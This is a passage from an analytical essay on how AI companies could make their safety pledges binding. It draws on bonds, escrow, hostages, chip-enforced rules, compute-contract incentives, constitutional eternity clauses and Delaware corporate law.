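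Spending plans are even weaker commitments. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. They can't recover what they have already spent, but they can cancel the rest.

A public pledge binds a firm, but only loosely. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. When OpenAI announced its programme in November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* described the access as much more restrictive than that, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* made a similar comparison. Altman's pledge gave the reporters this standard to judge the programme against. But OpenAI went ahead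 despite the likely criticism, and because it calls the programme a "first phase", it can still say fuller access is coming. The pledge would have bound the firm more tightly if it had included a date.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though this makes war more likely. Political scientists disagree about how often leaders face "audience costs", the penalties a domestic public imposes for backing down. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* fitted a model to governments' month-by-month decisions in disputes between 1993 and 2007, and found that audience costs tied their hands in 78 per cent of the pairings it examined. That estimate depends on the model, since nobody can observe the costs directly.

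Even if this argument is right, it may not apply to companies. Voters who feel let down can remove a president, but the public cannot dismiss an AI firm's chief executive for breaking a pledge. The directors can, but they may answer to shareholders who profit when the firm breaks its word.

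## What do hostages, bonds and escrow add to a promise?

Because the public can't dismiss a chief executive who breaks a pledge, a firm that wants people to believe it may have to put something else at risk. Economists use the word "hostage" for anything of value that a party loses if it breaks its promise. The term comes from rulers who sent a son or daughter to live at another ruler's court as a guarantee of peace. A bond is a hostage in the form of money. In an escrow, a third party holds the asset and releases it only when stated conditions are met.

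### Why a supplier wants a hostage

The economist Oliver Williamson studied hostages in ordinary trade in *Credible Commitments* (1983). Suppose a manufacturer asks a supplier for a part that nobody else uses. The supplier has to spend 4 on special tools and then 6 to make the part, so they agree on a price of 10. Before delivery, the manufacturer's own sales fall, and the part is now worth only 7 to it. It cancels, because it would lose 3 by paying 10. The cancellation is wasteful, since a part worth 7 costs only 6 to make once the supplier has the tools. A supplier who foresees the cancellation won't buy the tools.

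Now suppose the manufacturer gives the supplier a hostage worth 4, which the supplier keeps if the manufacturer cancels the order. The manufacturer would lose 4 by cancelling and 3 by buying, so it buys. If the part were worth only 5, the manufacturer would lose 5 by buying, so it would cancel and forfeit the 4. Cancelling is the right outcome in that case, because the part would cost more to make than it is worth. The supplier recovers its 4 either way.

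The manufacturer's hostage works well because it equals the harm that cancelling does to the supplier. A larger one would push the manufacturer to buy parts that cost more to make than they are worth. A firm that promises not to release a dangerous AI model can't match its hostage to the harm, because the harm could exceed everything the firm owns. At best it can put up enough to offset what it would gain by breaking the promise.

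Williamson also considered that whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to keep it. He suggested that a king who loves two daughters equally should send the plainer one, because the captor will be less inclined to keep her. An asset that only its owner values deters the owner just as well and gives the holder no reason to invent a breach, but it can't compensate the holder for a real one. The supplier in the example needs something it can spend, so the manufacturer has to trust it not to find excuses for keeping the 4.

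### Future customers as a hostage

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers would keep a firm honest without help from the courts. They assumed that managers care only about money and that news travels perfectly, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all by the next period. They found that a firm selling at the ordinary competitive price will still cheat, because that price only just covers its costs and it gives up no profit when its customers leave.

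Suppose a good version of a product costs 10 to make and a shoddy one costs 7, and buyers can't tell which they have until they use it. At a price of 10, an honest firm earns nothing extra, while a cheat earns 3 once. If the price is 10.15 and the interest rate is 5 per cent a year, the honest firm earns 0.15 every year, which is worth 0.15/0.05 = 3 today. The cheat earns 3.15 at the end of the first year and nothing afterwards, which is worth 3.15/1.05 = 3. At any higher price, honesty is more profitable. The premium has to be larger if the cheat can also increase its output, or if customers are slow to learn of the cheating and later forget it.

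Extra profit normally attracts new firms, which would bid the price down until honesty was no longer more profitable than cheating. Klein and Leffler argue that firms instead compete for customers by spending on assets they couldn't resell if they closed, such as advertising. The price premium pays for these assets, and a firm that cheats loses their value. Spending that looks wasteful therefore gives customers some reason to trust the firm.

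An AI firm's reputation is a hostage of this kind, because customers who pay by usage could quickly cut their spending if they lost trust in the firm. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that such customers provided 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, told the magazine that unsafe or unreliable results can be very costly for customers, and that this makes responsible development commercially valuable.

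Customers have reason to leave a firm whose model botches their accounts, but they lose nothing when the same model helps a stranger make a weapon, and they may never hear about it. Customers also reward fast releases. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. A firm that breaks a safety promise in order to release a model on time may keep more customers than one that keeps its word and falls behind.

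### How large does a bond have to be?

A bond can make up the shortfall. Let G be what the firm gains by breaking its promise, B the bond, R the future business it would lose if people found out, and p the chance that someone finds the breach and a judge confirms it. On average, breaking the promise costs the firm p(B + R), so a firm that cares only about money keeps its word if

p(B + R) ≥ G.

The smallest bond that works is G/p − R, where G is the firm's gain from breaking its promise, p is the probability of exposure, and R is the business it would lose if exposed. If an early release would earn the firm $2 billion and exposure would cost it $1 billion in lost business, the bond must be at least $2 billion/p − $1 billion.

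| Chance that a breach is found and judged | Smallest bond that deters it |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1 billion |
| 50% | $3 billion |
| 25% | $7 billion |
| 10% | $19 billion |

Doubling p deters the firm as much as doubling both B and R, and is often cheaper. Raising p from 10 to 20 per cent cuts the necessary bond from $19 billion to $9 billion. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, tying up the extra $10 billion could cost the firm as much as $500 million a year, enough to pay for many inspectors.

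But p is hard to raise, because someone must notice the breach and report it, and a judge must rule on it before the firm can settle quietly. If each of these three steps has an 80% chance of success, p is only about 50%.

Judges also sometimes punish firms that kept their promises. Suppose an honest firm has a 10 per cent chance of losing its bond and its reputation. Deterrence then depends on how much more likely a firm is to be punished if it cheats. With p at 50 per cent, B + R must be at least $2 billion/(0.5 − 0.1), or $5 billion, which means a bond of $4 billion instead of $3 billion. The honest firm would also lose $500 million on average, so it will reasonably ask for a precise definition of a breach, even one that leaves some loopholes.

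*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors, presents a mathematical model of a race between AI developers. Developers can skip safety precautions to move faster, and they can choose whether to sign an agreement to act safely. When peers or an institution sanctioned signatories who broke their word, voluntary agreements led to good outcomes for society in every version of a short race that the researchers considered. Without the sanction, a developer that intends to skip the precautions loses nothing by signing, so its signature is no reason to trust it. The model supports attaching penalties to pledges, but it doesn't show how large a real penalty should be.

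### The parts of an escrow

Suppose a firm promises not to release a model until its safeguards have passed an outside test, and puts $3 billion in escrow to back the promise. It has to settle what the asset is, who holds it, what triggers forfeiture, who judges whether that has happened, when the firm gets the asset back, and who receives it if it is forfeited.

Cash or government debt is a better asset to pledge than the firm's own shares, which may be worth little by the time anyone claims them. Firms can also pledge assets other than money. Software companies, for example, often deposit their source code with an agent, who gives it to a customer if the company fails. The holder should not depend on the firm for other business, since a bank that hopes to manage the firm's next share sale has reason to be lenient.

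The trigger should be an event that outsiders can see. Whether a model is unsafe can be disputed for years, but anyone can check whether the firm released it before the tester published a pass. The judge should be separate from the holder, so that the holder only has to follow an instruction. The judge should also have a deadline, because a firm that can keep a case going for five years may find that the market has changed and the forfeit no longer does it much harm.

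Choosing who receives the forfeit is difficult. A rival, or a government department that could spend the money, would have a motive to allege breaches. If the holder destroys the asset instead, nobody gains from accusing the firm, even when the accusation is true. A charity with no connection to AI is a reasonable compromise if it can't waive its claim. Otherwise the firm could break the promise and offer the charity half the money to drop the matter, much as Schelling's house seller could have paid the holder of the buyer's bet to cancel it.

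### When the prize outgrows the deposit

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine escrow in a harder case than a company's: how the United States could convince rival governments that, if it alone acquired extremely powerful AI, it would not use the technology to threaten their survival. The United States might deposit money, other assets or computing power with a third party and get them back only if it kept its word. Patell and Guest consider this more promising than spending money to look sincere, because a deposit reduces what the country gains by cheating. They also find problems with the idea, and a firm would face similar ones.

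They could not find a satisfactory time to return the deposit. If the United States got it back on a fixed date, or once AI had reached a certain level, it could wait, collect the money and then attack. One of their solutions is an asset that can stay in escrow indefinitely because its owner can still use it. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and operate them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Alternatively, the United States could get its deposit back long after AI reached the agreed level, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

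An AI firm could do something similar with someone else's data centre, whose owner would cut off access on a judge's order. But the owner may also have invested in the firm, and could then lose money by obeying.

The size of the deposit is also a problem. A very large one is politically impossible, and a small one won't deter a government that wants to attack. Powerful AI might also make a country so rich that a sum that looks enormous today would later seem trivial. In the bond condition, G would grow while B stayed the same. If the gain from breaking the promise rises from $2 billion to $20 billion, with p at 50 per cent and R at $1 billion, the necessary bond rises from $3 billion to $39 billion. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

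Finally, a country with overwhelming power might take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest's partial remedy is for the holder to destroy the assets as soon as it notices an attack, so that the attacker would have to strike the holder and the victim at the same moment. A firm is less likely to use force than to sue the holder or lobby the government to cancel the arrangement. Destroying the assets would help here too if the holder could act within days, before a lawsuit or lobbying could succeed.

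Patell and Guest describe their escrow as speculative and doubt that the United States would accept it today. They also point out that a deposit doesn't always have to outweigh the whole prize, because rivals who are unsure whether AI will ever confer such power, or whether the United States would abuse it, may need only modest reassurance. The same is true of a regulator that already mostly trusts a firm.

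### Coal mines and the bonds that stayed at home

An American coal company that strips the soil off a hillside to reach coal promises to restore the land afterwards, but is tempted to walk away once the coal is gone. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires the company to post a bond before it receives a permit. The bond must be large enough to pay for the regulator to finish the restoration if the company doesn't.

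The regulator returns the bond in stages. It can release up to 60 per cent once the company has refilled and regraded the site, but keeps some of the rest until plants have grown back. The company remains responsible for the plants for at least five years after the last planting, or ten in dry regions. The company can't simply wait out the deposit, because release depends on finished work. It also helps that an inspector can see an unfilled pit, so p is high, and that engineers can estimate the cost of filling it.

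Companies usually buy the bond from an insurer, which promises to pay the regulator and then recovers the money from the company. The insurer therefore has its own reason to check the company's finances and to charge risky companies more.

The Act also let states accept self-bonding, a much cheaper alternative in which a company that passed tests of its financial strength could back the promise with its own word, without an insurer or a deposit. Then the coal industry declined, and in 2015 and 2016 three of its largest companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy. Alpha had $411 million of self-bonds in Wyoming, but its settlement with the state gave Wyoming a priority claim to only $61 million. When Peabody left bankruptcy in 2017, it replaced its self-bonds with guarantees from outside insurers.

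A self-bond backs a company's promise with assets that the company keeps, instead of handing them over as a hostage. It is worth most when the company is rich and likely to keep its promise anyway, and least when the company is desperate. An AI firm that points to its own cash as proof that it could pay for any damage is offering a self-bond, because its managers can still spend the cash on something else.

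Even a proper bond would do less for AI than for mining. A regulator can use a forfeited mining bond to fill in the pit, but if a firm publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), no amount of money will retrieve the copies. In that case, the bond works only if it deters the firm from publishing them.

### Rules enforced by chips

A more radical approach is to build the restraint into the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed this in 2025 in a set of papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. An extra processor beside each AI chip would check the chip's activity against a set of rules, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The rules might, for example, stop the chip from taking part in a training run above an agreed size. The parties could update the rules and give each one an expiry date, so a firm might bind itself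 for two years without binding its successors permanently.

If this worked, the chip would block a breach before it happened, so nobody would have to discover one or collect a penalty. The ropes that held Homer's Ulysses worked the same way, while the oath about the cattle relied on a punishment that came too late. Patell and Guest call such restraints foreclosure guarantees because they remove the forbidden option.

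The technology does not exist yet, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate by the FlexHEG researchers that it may take several years to develop. A rule would restrain only the chips that contained the extra processor, so outsiders would still have to check that the firm had no chips without it. The rule could also miss the real danger, since a model that can't design weapons may still speed up the general research that weapons depend on.

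Whoever can update the rules becomes the enforcer. If the firm alone holds the key, it can rewrite the rules as easily as it can rewrite a safety framework. If an outside body holds it, that body gains great power over the firm. An expiry date limits the damage from a badly chosen rule, but the firm may wait for that date, as it may with an escrow.

### Hostages that penalise slowing down

Hostages can also hold a firm to a course that makes its safety promises harder to keep. AI developers need enormous amounts of computing power to train and run their models, and suppliers want long contracts before they build the chips and data centres. Anthropic's contracts became known in 2026, when it filed a prospectus for a planned public share sale.

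CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft, says Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. It had agreed to pay at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft "regardless of usage". It also owed about $161.2 billion on equipment leases, related to the chip company Broadcom, that neither side could normally cancel. These commitments total $413.7 billion, or 80 per cent of the expected spending. If Anthropic uses less of Amazon's or Google's compute than it has agreed to buy, it must pay the difference. According to Mint's *Explained*, it can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach.

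The suppliers want these clauses for the same reason Williamson's toolmaker wanted a hostage. Amazon has built a data centre campus dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models, and would be in trouble if Anthropic left. So the contracts probably have nothing to do with safety, but they still change the cost of a pause.

Suppose a safety pause would lose a firm $10 billion in revenue. If the firm paid for compute only as it was used, it might save $6 billion during the pause, so pausing would cost it $4 billion. If it has to pay the $6 billion anyway, pausing costs the full $10 billion. This cost is G in the bond condition, the gain from breaking the promise to pause. With p at 50 per cent and R at $1 billion, the bond needed to make the firm pause rises from $7 billion to $19 billion. A supplier will also notice a missed payment on the day it is due, whereas a breach of a safety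 promise may never be discovered.

How much pressure this puts on Anthropic depends partly on what it pauses. Anthropic told investors that its customers want more compute than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Chips that stop training a new model can therefore serve customers of the existing ones, so a pause in training costs less than a pause in sales. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In its IPO filing, Anthropic also warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

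Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $895.4 billion at the end of September 2026. Observer gives $900.9 billion from a filing of 10 November, mostly for compute and running as far as 2045. Published estimates combine contracts with different terms, so they don't all measure money that Anthropic must pay whatever happens (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026).

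The payments due soon are a better guide to the pressure on managers. Anthropic has $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. But it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, enough to cover nearly two years of such payments without any revenue. It could therefore afford a pause of a few months now.

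The pressure will increase if revenue doesn't grow. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. By then, managers may see a long pause as a threat to the company's survival. According to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft prospectus already described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive. Dario Amodei nevertheless called on the industry to slow down in September 2026. Mowshowitz reads the public filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless its rivals do too.

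Compute contracts don't have to work this way. CNA reports that Anthropic's agreements with Elon Musk's company xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, are largely cancellable with 90 days' notice. A firm that expected to pause could negotiate similar terms with other suppliers, or a narrower clause that suspends its minimum payments for as long as an independent evaluator confirms that it has stopped for safety reasons. Suppliers would charge for these terms, since they would bear part of the cost of the pause.

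## What do constitutions that forbid their own amendment show?

A firm that posts a deposit loses money if it breaks its promise, but a firm that grows rich enough may decide to accept the loss. Constitutions more often rely on entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. Some contain an eternity clause, which no amendment may lawfully alter. Countries have used these devices for more than two centuries, so there is far more evidence about how they fail than about similar clauses in the charters of AI firms.

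### From ordinary law to eternity clause

A simple majority can repeal an ordinary law at any time. Israel has no single written constitution. Its Basic Laws serve as one, and its parliament can pass them by a simple majority. According to *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, some of these laws need more votes to change.

A supermajority rule gives a minority a veto. Brazil's legislators must approve an amendment twice by a three-fifths majority, so 41 per cent of them can block it indefinitely. Even so, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) class the rule as fairly flexible in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*.

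Other countries delay amendments. In Norway, legislators must propose an amendment shortly after one general election and can't vote on it until after the next, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), so voters can learn about a proposal before they elect the legislators who will decide on it. A delay gives a panic time to pass, but it won't stop a majority that still wants the change years later.

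An eternity clause leaves no lawful way to make the change it forbids, no matter how large the majority or how long it waits. Drafters can also forbid amendment for a fixed period. Bolivia's 1828 constitution ruled out any amendment until 1838, but the country replaced it in 1831.

Yaniv Roznai, a legal scholar, searched 742 national constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2015 for unamendable provisions. He found them in about a sixth of those adopted before 1945, about a quarter of those from 1945 to 1988, and more than half of those since. These counts don't show whether the provisions work, since a country can adopt one and then replace the whole constitution three years later.

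### Amending the amendment rule

Suppose a constitution requires 75 per cent of legislators to approve a third presidential term, but lets 60 per cent change the article that sets this threshold. A party with 60 per cent of the seats can first lower the threshold and then lift the term limit. If changing a clause takes a share T of the votes, and changing the rule that sets T takes a share S, a party needs only the smaller of the two shares to change the clause.

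Legislators can sometimes get around an eternity clause, which bans amendment of a provision, by repealing the clause and then amending the provision. Under Article V of the United States Constitution, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but the article does not forbid an amendment that deletes this guarantee. *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that no rule in the Constitution is truly unamendable.

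Article 248 of El Salvador's constitution required one legislature to approve an amendment and the next to ratify it. In April 2024 the ruling party, Nuevas Ideas, and its allies approved an amendment to Article 248 itself that would let legislators change the constitution without waiting for a new legislature, as Sánchez recounts in *Una Constitución de El Salvador a la medida de Nayib Bukele*. The next legislature, where the party held 54 of the 60 seats, ratified it. In 2025 legislators used the new rule to abolish the limit on presidential terms in a single day, by 57 votes to 3, according to TRT Español's *Reforma histórica en El Salvador habilita a Bukele para la reelección indefinida*. President Nayib Bukele has since registered to run for a third consecutive term in 2027, La Nación reports in *Bukele buscará un tercer mandato consecutivo en 2027 en El Salvador* (2026).

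The first step followed the old procedure exactly, but the delay gave voters no say because they had elected the second legislature in February 2024, two months before the outgoing one approved the amendment. Norway avoids this problem by requiring legislators to propose amendments early in a term. A firm that requires notice before it changes a safety rule should likewise give that notice before the directors' election.

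Article 248 also forbade amending the principle that the presidency must change hands. This ban did not help either, because nobody with the power to enforce it was willing to. Judges chosen by the ruling party had already let Bukele run for a second consecutive term, which the constitution prohibited.

### Germany's written clause and India's unwritten one

The best-known eternity clause is Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law, the constitution West Germany adopted in 1949. Two-thirds of each chamber of parliament can amend most of the Basic Law, but Article 79(3) bars any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the principle that the states take part in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 establishes a democratic and social federal state in which the people hold power and the law binds the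 government.

The Basic Law's drafters were thinking of 1933, when the German parliament passed the Enabling Act. It let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Nazis obtained the necessary two-thirds majority by intimidating deputies and keeping the Communists out, and then claimed to have taken power legally. The drafters knew that a clause could not stop a revolution, but it could keep one from appearing legal.

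Article 79(3) does not list itself among the provisions it protects. German jurists generally read it as protecting itself anyway, since otherwise it would be almost useless. The one way around it is Article 146, which lets the German people replace the Basic Law with a new constitution, so anyone who wants to abolish the protected principles has to do so openly.

*From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?* (Landau, Dixon and Roznai, 2019) reported that the German Constitutional Court had never declared a constitutional provision unconstitutional. This may be because Germany's ban on certain amendments deters parliament from trying them, or because the judges interpret the ban narrowly. In 1970 the court upheld an amendment that let the state tap people's phones without telling them or letting them challenge it in court, though three judges dissented.

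India's Supreme Court created the equivalent of an eternity clause, which the country's constitution lacks. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the court held by seven votes to six that Parliament could amend any article but not change the constitution's "basic structure". The next day Indira Gandhi's government chose one of the dissenters as chief justice, passing over three more senior judges who had ruled against it.

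The doctrine survived, and in 1975 the court used it to strike down an amendment that had barred courts from reviewing Gandhi's own election. Parliament then tried the loophole in 1976, amending the amendment rule to say that its power had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. In *Minerva Mills* (1980), the court struck this down too, reasoning that Parliament could not use a limited power to give itself an unlimited one.

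The same reasoning would have stopped the Salvadoran manoeuvre, but it gives judges much power because they decide what belongs to the basic structure. In 2015 the Indian court struck down an amendment that would have reduced judges' control over judicial appointments. The judges may have been right that their independence was at stake, but they were also protecting their own power. A firm that gives trustees final authority to interpret a principle as broad as "safety" can expect similar disputes.

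### How long do constitutions last?

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton collected 792 constitutions adopted in independent states since 1789. By 2006 countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82. The average constitution lasted 17 years, and only 19 per cent were likely to last fifty years.

The researchers then estimated how easy each constitution was to amend under its own procedures. Constitutions one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for those one standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer where a court could review whether laws complied with them.

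Their explanation is that a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows will amend it if that is easy, and may discard it if not. Brazil's constitution of 1934 barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Alberto Fujimori in Peru also oversaw new constitutions when their legislatures would not amend the old ones. In the 1990s, presidents of Brazil and Argentina got extra terms by amendment, and the constitutions survived.

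These figures measure how long documents last, not how long their restraints last. Brazil's newer constitution outlived the one that Vargas abolished partly because it gave the president what he wanted. The 70 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that founders who care about one particular promise should make that promise easy to amend. The evidence better supports making the rest of the charter easy to amend, so that successors who want to change something else don't have to replace the whole document.

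Ginsburg and Melton attribute the survival of Norway's 1814 constitution to its flexibility, and write in *Norway's Enduring Constitution* that a constitution that is too rigid "will force its subjects to replace it". But Norway's amendment article also forbids amendments that contradict the constitution's principles or alter its spirit.

Ginsburg and Melton later found, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), that a country's "amendment culture", the shared attitude to whether amending is desirable, is a better predictor of how often it amends its constitution than its formal amendment rule. This casts doubt on how much formal rules matter, and it weakens their earlier result because they had ranked constitutions by their procedures.

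Culture is hard to measure, though. Ginsburg and Melton measured it by the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that by this measure the United States has a fossilized culture, because Americans never amended their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But the Articles required every state to agree to an amendment, so that rule, rather than a cultural aversion to change, may explain why they were never amended.

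*Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* considers another factor, how much the people who must consent to an amendment differ in what they want. When their preferences are similar, they can amend more often and more substantially. The same applies to a firm, where a requirement that four of five directors agree restrains very little if the chief executive chose all five.

### Honduras

Few countries have protected a rule as heavily as Honduras protected its presidential term limit. Its 1982 constitution allowed each person only one four-year term as president. Article 374 made the limit unamendable, and under Article 239 anyone who tried to change it would lose their office and be barred from public office for ten years. Promoting re-election was also a crime punishable by five to ten years in prison (Marsteintredet 2015, *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable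 Constitutional Provisions*).

In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a non-binding vote on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents believed that he wanted to remove the term limit, though he never admitted it. Soldiers forced him onto a plane to Costa Rica. The constitution gave Congress no power to remove a president, but Congress justified its own unlawful grab for power by announcing that he had forfeited his office under Article 239, a clause meant to prevent such grabs.

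Landau (2015) reports in *Honduras* that in 2012 Congress, on the National Party's initiative, illegally replaced four of the five judges on the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. A former president and fifteen of the party's legislators then asked the new judges to set aside the term limit. On 22 April 2015 the judges unanimously set aside the limit, the ban on amending it and the penalties. They held that the limit violated voters' freedom of choice and free speech, and that it had outlived its purpose. Juan Orlando Hernández, the National Party president, won a second term in 2017.

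Courts elsewhere had struck down amendments for violating a constitution's basic principles, but the Honduran term limit was in the original text. Landau calls the judges' analysis "strikingly weak". He and Brian Sheppard point out in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* (2015) that the political forces behind the case had also removed Zelaya, supposedly to defend the same limit.

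Colombia had no eternity clause, but in 2010 its Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from holding a referendum that would have let him run for a third consecutive term. Uribe obeyed the ruling even though he was popular. Honduras had a much stricter text, so the difference between the two countries came from the independence of their judges.

A president can also defy a court that enforces an unamendable rule. In 2009 Niger's Constitutional Court ruled that the president could not hold a referendum to stay in office, because the constitution forbade any amendment to the term limit. He dissolved the court and held the referendum anyway, and the army overthrew him the next year.

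These cases are dramatic, and a clause that works is harder to notice. No Mexican president has served a second term under the constitution of 1917. Elkins and colleagues credit Mexicans' wide respect for the document. They argue that writing a rule down helps people enforce it themselves, because everyone then knows what counts as a violation and is more confident that others will join in resisting one.

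### Whom does a constitution bind?

Some philosophers object to entrenchment even when it works. Rousseau thought it absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. Holmes (1988) answers him in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*. According to Kis, Holmes argues that a collection of individuals can't act as a group until they have settled how to make decisions. If every vote could reopen the question of how to vote, they would never decide anything else. By making the procedure hard to change, the founders of a democracy give later generations the means to govern themselves.

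Waldron answers that adopting majority voting is not self-binding, because it doesn't rule out any particular result, whereas Ulysses ruled out one particular act, swimming to the Sirens. Holmes's argument therefore supports entrenching voting rules and regular elections, but not a ban on certain laws. It would similarly support a charter clause specifying who elects the directors more readily than one forbidding the directors to release a certain kind of model. A ban also faces Waldron's objection about good-faith disagreement.

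Kis's defence of entrenchment depends on some procedures being more reliable than others. To identify these, he starts with a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, a majority of three voters is right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of a very large electorate is almost always right. This seems to favour putting every question to as many people as possible.

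But the theorem assumes that voters stay as well informed when there are more of them. Kis points out that someone with one vote among millions will almost never decide the result, and so has little reason to study the question. If each voter's chance of being right falls to 45 per cent, a majority vote among three is right only about 43 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. Members of a small body have more reason to study because they know that their votes count. The same argument favours a few trustees over thousands of shareholders, if the firm gives the trustees the information they need.

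By 2000, Elster had come to think that constitution-makers mostly bind other people. The Honduran clause fits this view, because the assembly that wrote it was restraining future presidents. *Ulysses Rebound* defends such rules by arguing that a commitment can be real without being self-imposed, since people often have commitments they did not choose. That may be true, as it is of a child's obligations to her parents, but it leaves open which of our predecessors' rules we ought to accept.

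Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after about 19 years, because he calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead by then. Coincidentally, half of all constitutions last no more than 19 years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton.

### Founders and their successors

A firm's membership changes much faster. If a fifth of its directors and shareholders leave each year, half of the original group will be gone in just over three years. On Jefferson's reasoning, a founder's charter clause should expire at that point.

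But people choose to join a company, whereas most people are born into their country. An investor who buys shares after the founders have published a restriction has accepted it, and he can offer a lower price if he expects it to reduce profits. An engineer who dislikes the restriction can work elsewhere. Binding successors is therefore easier to justify in a firm than in a country, although this argument doesn't cover shareholders who invested before the founders added the restriction, or staff who would forfeit valuable shares by leaving.

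Investors and staff are free to leave, which also makes the clause harder to keep. A firm that needs several billion dollars for its next model can't easily refuse investors who will pay only if it drops the restriction. Its staff could also move together to a new company without the rule, so that the old charter would bind a firm with no employees. This is the corporate version of what Vargas did in 1937. Founders who entrench a safety rule therefore also need to restrict the sale or transfer of the firm's models, or their successors can leave the rule intact and move the business elsewhere.

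Founders do have one advantage, because the courts are outside the firm. The Honduran Congress replaced four of five constitutional judges, but a chief executive can't replace the judges who will hear a case about the company's charter. However, a court acts only when someone with the right to sue brings a case, and that person may depend on the firm or have agreed to waive the right. Founders lose the advantage if they leave enforcement to trustees whom the firm can replace, because enforcement then depends on the people the clause is supposed to restrain.

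## Which provisions can company and trust law make hard to undo?

The founders of an AI firm can put a safety promise in a document that the next board can rewrite at its first meeting, or in one that nobody can change without going to court. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law determines most of what their founders can make hard to change. The table lists the main legal instruments, roughly from weakest to strongest.

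| Instrument | Who can undo it, and how | Who can sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Board policy | The board, by a simple vote | Usually nobody |
| Bylaw | Usually the board alone, or the shareholders | A shareholder |
| Charter clause | The board and a majority of the voting stock | A shareholder |
| Supermajority or class vote | The board and the larger majority, or the class concerned | A shareholder |
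| Special share with a veto | The holder, by consenting | The holder |
| Contract with an outsider | The outsider, by agreeing to a change, or the firm, by paying damages | The outsider |
| Irrevocable licence | The licensee, by giving it up | The licensee |
| Irrevocable trust | A court, or people whom the trust's terms or state law allow to amend it | The enforcer named in its terms |
| Ownership by a foundation | The foundation's board, usually with a regulator's or court's consent | Usually only a public official |

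Which provisions are hardest to undo depends on the drafting. A contract with an outsider who is unlikely to agree to changes may bind the firm more tightly than a special share whose holder wants to please it.

### Policies, bylaws and charter clauses

Safety frameworks are usually company policies, which appear at the top of the table. Outsiders generally can't sue to enforce one, though investors may have a claim if the firm lied to them about following it.

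Bylaws are a company's internal rules on matters such as meetings and elections. Shareholders can change them, and most charters let the board do so too. But shareholders can't use a bylaw to make the directors' decisions. In *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), a pension fund proposed a bylaw requiring the software company CA to reimburse shareholders who successfully campaigned for their own board candidates. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the bylaw would be invalid because it could make directors pay even when their duties to the company required them to refuse. A bylaw banning the release of a dangerous model would probably face the same objection.

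A charter clause can go further by giving a decision to someone other than the board. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* rules, the board manages the company except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The Code's *Formation* rules also let a clause depend on outside events, including "a determination or action by any person or body". Founders could therefore turn the promise about biological weapons into a clause that forbids the release of certain models until a named evaluator has published a passing result. If managers ignored the clause, a shareholder could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to stop the release.

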